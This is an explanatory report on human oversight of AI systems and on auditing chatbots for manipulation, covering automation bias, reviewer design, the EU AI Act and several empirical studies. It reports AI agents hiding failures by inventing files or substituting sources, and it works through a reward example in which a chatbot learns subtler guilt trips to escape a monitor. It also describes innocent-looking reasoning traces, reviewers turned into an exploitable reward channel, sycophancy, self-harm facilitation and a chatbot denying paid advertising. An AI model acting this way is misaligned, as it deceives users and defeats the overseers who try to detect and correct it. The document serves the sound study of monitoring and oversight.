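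But overseers can also err by trying to redo all the work. Faas and colleagues asked 12 people with experience of marking student tests to oversee an AI system that had marked some. Each had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Most started re-marking every answer and comparing their marks with the system's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some said they felt useless, bored or tired.

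On reflection, the participants preferred to look for answers the system was likely to get wrong or cases where a mistake would matter most, such as a student on the edge of failing. One said the layout of the answers had made them fall back into old marking habits. The workshops were small and did not measure how many errors people caught, so they are evidence about how oversight feels and how people approach it. But anyone who reviews a chatbot's output faces the same choice, because they cannot read all of it. A reviewer without a better plan may check only a small part, and check it badly.

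### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, and the worse prepared the operator is for the rare occasions when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents in four steps:

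1. Catching an agent's mistakes takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task.
2. People keep these abilities by using them.
3. Agents take over the work that exercised them and leave people with approvals.
4. People therefore become worse at catching mistakes as they rely on agents more.

New workers who have always used an agent for a task may never learn enough to judge its work.

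The evidence for the third and fourth steps is suggestive. Mitchell and colleagues cite self-reports from developers, research on reduced critical thinking, and early brain-activity measurements of people who wrote essays with a language model. Gaube and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, which reported that they risk losing skill after working with AI. An observational study can't rule out other causes, and none of this work followed people whose job is to watch for manipulation. Conversation reviewers might lose the habit of judging a conversation without a classifier's opinion, though they don't hand over the task of talking to users the way a programmer hands over coding.

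One of three replies that Mitchell and colleagues consider is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. This shows that adapting will be harder, but not that people will fail to adapt.

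Better explanations and logs are unlikely to solve the problem on their own, though Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who think they will. Explanations can be wrong, people seldom study them closely, and a clear explanation can make an overseer trust a bad decision more. Better tools also don't help an overseer who has been approving actions for six hours.

Efforts to align a system may not remove the need for close oversight. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers often pursue alignment by training on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable and confident answers even when those answers make them less critical. If the raters' judgement declines, training on their ratings will not repair it.

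### Designing the job better

Faas and colleagues argue that oversight should be good work, because bored or confused people do it badly. They used their workshops and a psychological theory of job design to produce twelve considerations for the software that overseers use. For example, the marking system could have a "change grading" button but no "accept" button, to avoid encouraging people to go through every test. It could also show how certain the AI is on each type of exercise, gather borderline cases in one place and let overseers discuss odd cases together.

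Participants liked the idea of an AI with a human name and a friendly manner that they could talk to about its decisions. Faas and colleagues warn that this could increase bias, and it seems particularly unwise for a system that might manipulate people.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest measures that work against automation bias more directly:

- Overseers record their own judgement before they see the system's.
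- They regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- They take breaks and rotate between tasks.
- Nobody reviews an output if they would benefit from its approval.
- Managers plant known errors, called canaries, to check whether overseers catch them.

Canaries, which are problem conversations planted to test a reviewer, can help show whether a change in approval rates comes from the chatbot or the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer used to object to 10% of a chatbot's conversations and now objects to 5%. The chatbot may have improved, or the reviewer may now be missing half the problems. Improvement is more likely if the reviewer still catches 18 of 20 canaries, while missed problems are more likely if they catch only 9. Canaries for manipulation would have to be fairly clear examples, because people often disagree about the harder cases.

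These measures have drawbacks. Tracking how long people spend on each decision is workplace surveillance, and people may try to improve their scores rather than their oversight. Some early evidence also suggests that people dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several measures together, but they did not test the combination.

### When the system can influence its overseer

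A chatbot, unlike a brake or a thermostat, can change the mind of the person supervising it, and the person best placed to notice manipulation is often its target.

Companies already ask users to oversee AI systems by telling them to check important answers or approve an agent's actions. Brooks could read everything ChatGPT wrote to him, but the conversation had damaged his ability to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred sycophantic models to less sycophantic ones and trusted them more. They also cite a study of real conversations with Claude in which users whose beliefs or actions became less in touch with reality rated those conversations favourably. If these findings hold, users' complaints will understate the problem.

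A reviewer who reads the conversation later is less exposed to manipulation, since the chatbot was not addressing them and knows little about them. Brooks also got help from outside the conversation by consulting a different chatbot. But long, fluent and confident messages can still mislead a reviewer as well as a user, and a reviewer may rely on the system's own account of what it did. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that hid failures from the people they worked for by inventing files or substituting sources. An agent that could predict what its overseer rarely checks could hide its failures there.

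Overseers can protect themselves to some extent by comparing an agent's summary with the raw record of its actions, which isn't affected by how the agent words the summary. When a system manipulates someone in conversation, its words are its actions, so there is no separate record to compare them with. The nearest equivalent is evidence about the user, such as whether they sleep less, stop seeing friends or spend ten hours a day on the app. Collecting this evidence would intrude on people's privacy, and Gaube and colleagues note that even ordinary oversight of conversations about health raises this problem.

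### Using a monitor as a reward

Objective design and human oversight can strengthen each other. If monitoring shows that a chatbot makes users feel guilty for leaving, its developers can look for the reward that encouraged this and change it. It is quicker to penalise whatever the monitor flags, but a system trained this way learns to avoid being flagged, either by no longer manipulating users or by hiding the manipulation.

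In this invented example, a chatbot earns more reward on average by hiding its manipulation than by being honest. Suppose obvious guilt trips earn 0.20 more reward than an honest goodbye, and the monitor flags them 90% of the time. Subtler guilt trips earn 0.15 more, and the monitor flags them 10% of the time. Each flag subtracts 1 point from the reward.

| Behaviour | Gain without the penalty | Average penalty | Gain with the penalty |
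|---|---|---|---|
| Honest goodbye | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obvious guilt trip | 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.70 |
| Subtle guilt trip | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The penalty shifts training from favouring the obvious guilt trip, which the monitor would catch nine times in ten, to favouring the subtle one, which it misses nine times in ten. The developers would see the number of flags fall sharply and could easily conclude that they had solved the problem. A penalty above 1.5 points would make honesty the best choice here, but only if no even subtler tactic existed. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment with simulated apples, the agent trained against a tampering detector learned to tamper slowly enough to escape it.

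Some models write a reasoning trace while working towards an answer. The trace can reveal a plan to mislead someone before the answer does, so it is valuable to a monitor. But Mitchell and colleagues note that a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect what drove its actions, and penalising suspicious traces could widen that gap by teaching the model to write innocent-looking ones. Developers who want to rely on traces therefore have a reason not to base the training reward on them.

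Keeping a monitor separate from training is difficult. If developers retrain a model ten times and release the version with the fewest flags, they have selected for avoiding the monitor, even though it never contributed to a reward. This pressure is much weaker than that from thousands of training steps, and ignoring the flags to avoid it would defeat the purpose of monitoring. A reasonable compromise is to use some monitors to guide changes and hold others back to check whether the changes worked.

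Human reviewers can become part of the reward in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which tired overseers approve plans that are easy to skim, training rewards those approvals, and the system learns to produce more such plans. The person then becomes "the exploitable part of the reward channel". They present this as a possibility and do not report a system in which it has happened, but the mechanism is the same as in the case of the raters who accepted more wrong answers after training.

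### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act deals with manipulation and human oversight in separate provisions. Article 5 bans harmful manipulative techniques. The ban has applied since February 2025 and is not limited to systems the Act classes as high-risk, so it can cover a chatbot or a recommender system.

Article 14 requires people to oversee high-risk systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, stay alert to automation bias, and override or disregard what the system produces. These duties resemble the four conditions fairly closely, but they do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for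 some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

The high-risk category covers uses that affect safety, health or fundamental rights, in fields such as medicine, education and justice. Many general chatbots and companion apps probably fall outside it, so the law may forbid them to manipulate users harmfully without requiring anyone to monitor them for it. Gaube and colleagues warn that even where Article 14 applies, compliance is hard to test. An inspector can confirm that a company has appointed an overseer and given them a stop button, but it is much harder to establish that the overseer would recognise when to press it.

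## Why does some influence go undetected?

Some influence goes undetected because people do not notice it or because they like it. Manipulative conversations may also be too rare for a small audit to find. Even with the full conversation, researchers cannot observe what the user would have believed without the system.

### People do not notice

A chatbot can advertise products without its users realising it. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that guessed users' interests and personality from their messages, chose a relevant product and worked it into its replies. They told 179 participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality, then randomly assigned each person to a version with no ads, unlabelled ads, or ads marked with a small "Sponsored" link. Each version ran on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, making six groups of about 30 people.

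Participants spent around half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, and the chatbot advertised to them about eight times per conversation. In the groups that saw ads, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular. Some thought the links were references. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" label said they had not noticed it.

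Participants who saw unlabelled ads from GPT-4o felt more positive about the products than the other groups. Compared with the average across all groups, 15.8% more of them said the chatbot had changed their mind about something. The groups were small, and these self-reports leave out any influence that participants did not notice.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by comparing people's preferences before and after a conversation. They gave 233 participants three imaginary situations, either purchases (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or emotional problems (such as a conflict with a friend). Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again.

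The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of steering the person toward a particular harmful option, and the third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics. The researchers counted it as a harmful shift when someone moved from the good option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another.

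| Version | Harmful shifts, purchases | Harmful shifts, emotional problems | Suspected a motive, purchases | Suspected a motive, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases (35.8% for the neutral version and 62.3% for the hidden goal), but those in the table match the effect size it reports.

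The list of tactics did not increase harmful shifts, but it seems to have made people more suspicious about purchases. A system that only has a bad goal may therefore be just as effective as one that uses textbook tactics, and harder to notice. The suspicion figures are probably too low, because the researchers counted only people who mentioned a hidden motive without being asked. The choices were also hypothetical, like the main investment decision in the Gemini study.

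### People may like it

Among the six groups in the advertising experiment, the one that saw unlabelled ads from GPT-4o rated its chatbot the most helpful, credible, relevant and convincing, ahead of the group that used GPT-4o without ads. But when Tang and colleagues had an AI judge compare a smaller model with and without ads, the judge scored the version with ads lower in every category.

People's approval seems to have depended partly on not knowing about the ads. Participants rated GPT-4o lower when its ads were labeled, and many objected once the researchers asked them about advertising in chatbots. Across all the groups, 26 people named manipulation as a drawback. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, people also approved of the version with a hidden goal. About 87% found it helpful with purchases and 86% with emotional problems.

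Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. The researchers studied disempowerment, their term for when people come to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. They usually could not tell whether this had happened, because a conversation rarely reveals someone's values or what they did next. So they mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have such an effect.

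Researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Another step grouped similar conversations and summarised them so that the researchers could study patterns without reading private messages. On a test set, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

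The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300), was a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. Severe risks of distorting users' value judgements or actions were less common, but each still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The researchers also found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their values in 0.018%. They consider these rates a lower bound because someone who later regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

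Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment potential, interactions with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average in conversations with signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. This is probably because the researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, whereas someone who has accepted a false belief usually does not know that it is false.

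These ratings don't directly measure manipulation. Users often asked for validation or a ready-made message to send, and some may prefer to let Claude decide. The people who give ratings may also differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Still, if people generally disliked such conversations, the ratings should have been lower.

The researchers also tested whether a reward model would correct for this preference. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, then selected answers using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers. The reward model therefore seemed less biased than users' raw ratings, but it did not solve the problem.

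### Manipulation may be rare

If 2% of a chatbot's conversations are manipulative and an auditor reads 100 at random, the probability that none of them is manipulative is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The auditor would need to read 149 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one manipulative conversation. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which learned to exploit the 2% of users who rewarded it, could pass a small audit this way.

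The severe cases in Anthropic's study were much rarer, at 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 47% chance of containing none, and an auditor would need to sample about 3,940 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

An automatic detector can check far more conversations than people can, but most of its flags may be false, as with the classifiers that monitor chatbots in use. For example, if 2% of 10,000 conversations are manipulative, a detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will produce 180 correct flags and 490 false ones.

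The detector flags 6.7% of all conversations, more than three times the true rate. If auditors know its error rates exactly, they can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false alarm rate. If the real rate is 6%, the detector will flag 7.7% of conversations, and auditors who still assume 5% will estimate that 3.2% are manipulative instead of the true 2%. People often disagree about what counts as manipulation, so error rates are hard to establish this precisely.

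Auditors can find more problems by focusing on the topics where problems are most likely. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. Much of a random sample would therefore be coding help. However, a targeted sample can miss problems in topics where nobody expects them.

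### Nobody sees what would have happened otherwise

Even an auditor who reads every conversation can only see how the chatbot behaved and how the user responded. The effect of a system on someone's belief is:

effect = what they believe after using it − what they would have believed without it

Once a person has used an AI system, nobody can observe what they would have chosen without it. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, 61.4% of choices about purchases shifted harmfully after a conversation with a version of the system that had a hidden goal, compared with 28.3% after a conversation with a neutral version. The hidden goal accounts for the difference of about 33 percentage points, but without the neutral group, a reader might attribute all of the harmful shifts to it.

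The lack of a comparison also limits what researchers can learn from the most serious cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. A language model labelled each message using a list of 28 behaviours, and its labels matched the majority human label in 77.9% of a sample the researchers checked.

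The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5% they attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% they misrepresented themselves as sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases.

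These figures describe some very harmful conversations, but they can't show how common such conversations are. The researchers recruited people who said they had been harmed, many of them through a support group, and excluded logs with no sign of delusions. The final sample therefore includes only people whose logs showed signs of delusions, and those 19 people could have come from 100,000 similar users or 10 million.

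The sample also cannot show that sycophancy caused the delusions, because the study has no matching logs from people who were unharmed. The study counts some behaviour as sycophantic that is common in ordinary conversation, such as summarising what a user has said. Romantic messages might prolong conversations, or people already absorbed in a conversation might be more likely to send them. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and that their sample is not representative.

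A sample of people who contacted researchers themselves is likely to miss slow influence. People who spent weeks believing a delusion may realise that something went wrong, but someone whose views changed a little each week has no obvious reason to contact a researcher.

Suppose a chatbot moves its users' opinions by 0.1 points a week on a scale from 0 to 100, and the changes add up to 5.2 points after a year. If opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, a simple experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the effect would need about 628,000 people in each group after one week, but only about 230 after a year. Real effects might fade or level off instead of accumulating, and researchers can find out only by continuing to measure.

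Following the same users over time doesn't show how they would have changed without the AI. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. New Claude models might have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

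### Holdout groups and long-term panels

A randomised holdout group is the most direct way to supply the missing comparison. A company randomly chooses some users to keep the old version of a system while everyone else gets the new one. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the change probably caused the difference, even if no user noticed it.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) shows how measuring people over several weeks can reveal a gradual effect, in this case a good one. In a randomised trial of a wellbeing app, the two groups started with similar levels of positive emotion, but people with the app reported more than the control group at weeks 4 and 6. Researchers who stopped after a few days might have missed the difference.

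Holdouts compare versions, so if the old and new chatbots flatter users equally, the groups will not differ. The results also depend on what the company measures. If it relies on ratings alone, it could be misled, as OpenAI seems to have been in its user trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends distinguishing between a system's behaviour, changes in how people use it, and what happens to those people, and deciding in advance which changes would count as harmful.

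Averages can also hide harm to a few people. If a chatbot shifts 2% of users by 20 points and no one else, the average moves by only 0.4 points. Under the same assumptions as before, a study would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect this. A large company has enough users, but it might struggle to get that many to answer a survey. It could instead compare outcomes among vulnerable users separately, if it could identify them without intruding on their privacy.

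The holdout group may also be exposed indirectly. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulated a social network in which AI gave some users' messages a slight bias. As people influenced one another, average opinion eventually moved by up to 8.9 times the AI's average one-off bias. If real networks behave similarly, people without the AI will also change their views, and comparing them with people who have it will underestimate the effect. Researchers could instead randomise whole communities, but would then have fewer units to compare.

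Panels, which survey the same people repeatedly, can follow users for longer than most experiments, but many participants drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and reached only 439 of them (37.1%) about a year later. Suppose 10% of those who returned had been harmed. The rate for the whole group could then be anywhere from about 4%, if none of the dropouts had been harmed, to about 67%, if all of them had. The researchers corrected for dropout statistically, but any such correction depends on assumptions about the people who left.

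Panels also can't easily separate the effects of heavy use from its causes. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* discusses a four-week chatbot experiment by Fang and colleagues. The types of chatbot and conversation the researchers assigned made no significant difference to the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already lonely or unhappy.

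Some trials combine random assignment with repeated measurement. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to Replika with people who played word games, and surveyed them again four weeks after the final interview. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had people talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days and reports that AI support shifted their preferences even when they had not chosen it. Its groups differed in the topics they discussed and whether they used text or voice, but it had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT.

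Such trials are probably the best available evidence on slow influence, although a month is short compared with how long people may use a companion app.

### Data access and disclosure

Independent researchers must rely largely on conversations that users give them. Moore and colleagues propose that companies share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases through secure repositories, and publish their safety research whatever the results. Borderline cases could reveal early warning signs, but researchers would also need a random sample of ordinary conversations and the total number of users to estimate how common harm is.

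Anthropic's study shows that a company can analyse a large random sample of conversations without having staff read private ones. But Anthropic analysed each conversation separately, so it could not follow a user over months, and it keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. It also used its own models to judge its own product. Other companies could use its published rating instructions on their own conversations, but outsiders can't check the original ratings without the data. Keeping records for longer would make slow influence easier to study but would reduce users' privacy.

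Disclosure is easier, but in the advertising experiment it often failed because people did not see the label. Only a handful clicked on it, while about 18 participants asked the chatbot about the ads. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest letting users ask about ads and control them within the conversation. This works only if the chatbot answers honestly, and one participant complained that it had denied being paid to advertise.

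Two of the researchers later wrote in Inside Retail that OpenAI was introducing ads in ChatGPT but had said the ads would not alter the chatbot's replies. Keeping ads separate from replies should make the ads easier to recognise, and outsiders could test OpenAI's promise by comparing replies with and without ads.

Disclosure is much less useful against manipulation that nobody intended. A company can label ads because it knows which advertisers have paid it, but it cannot label flattery that its chatbot learned from users' ratings unless it has already detected the flattery.
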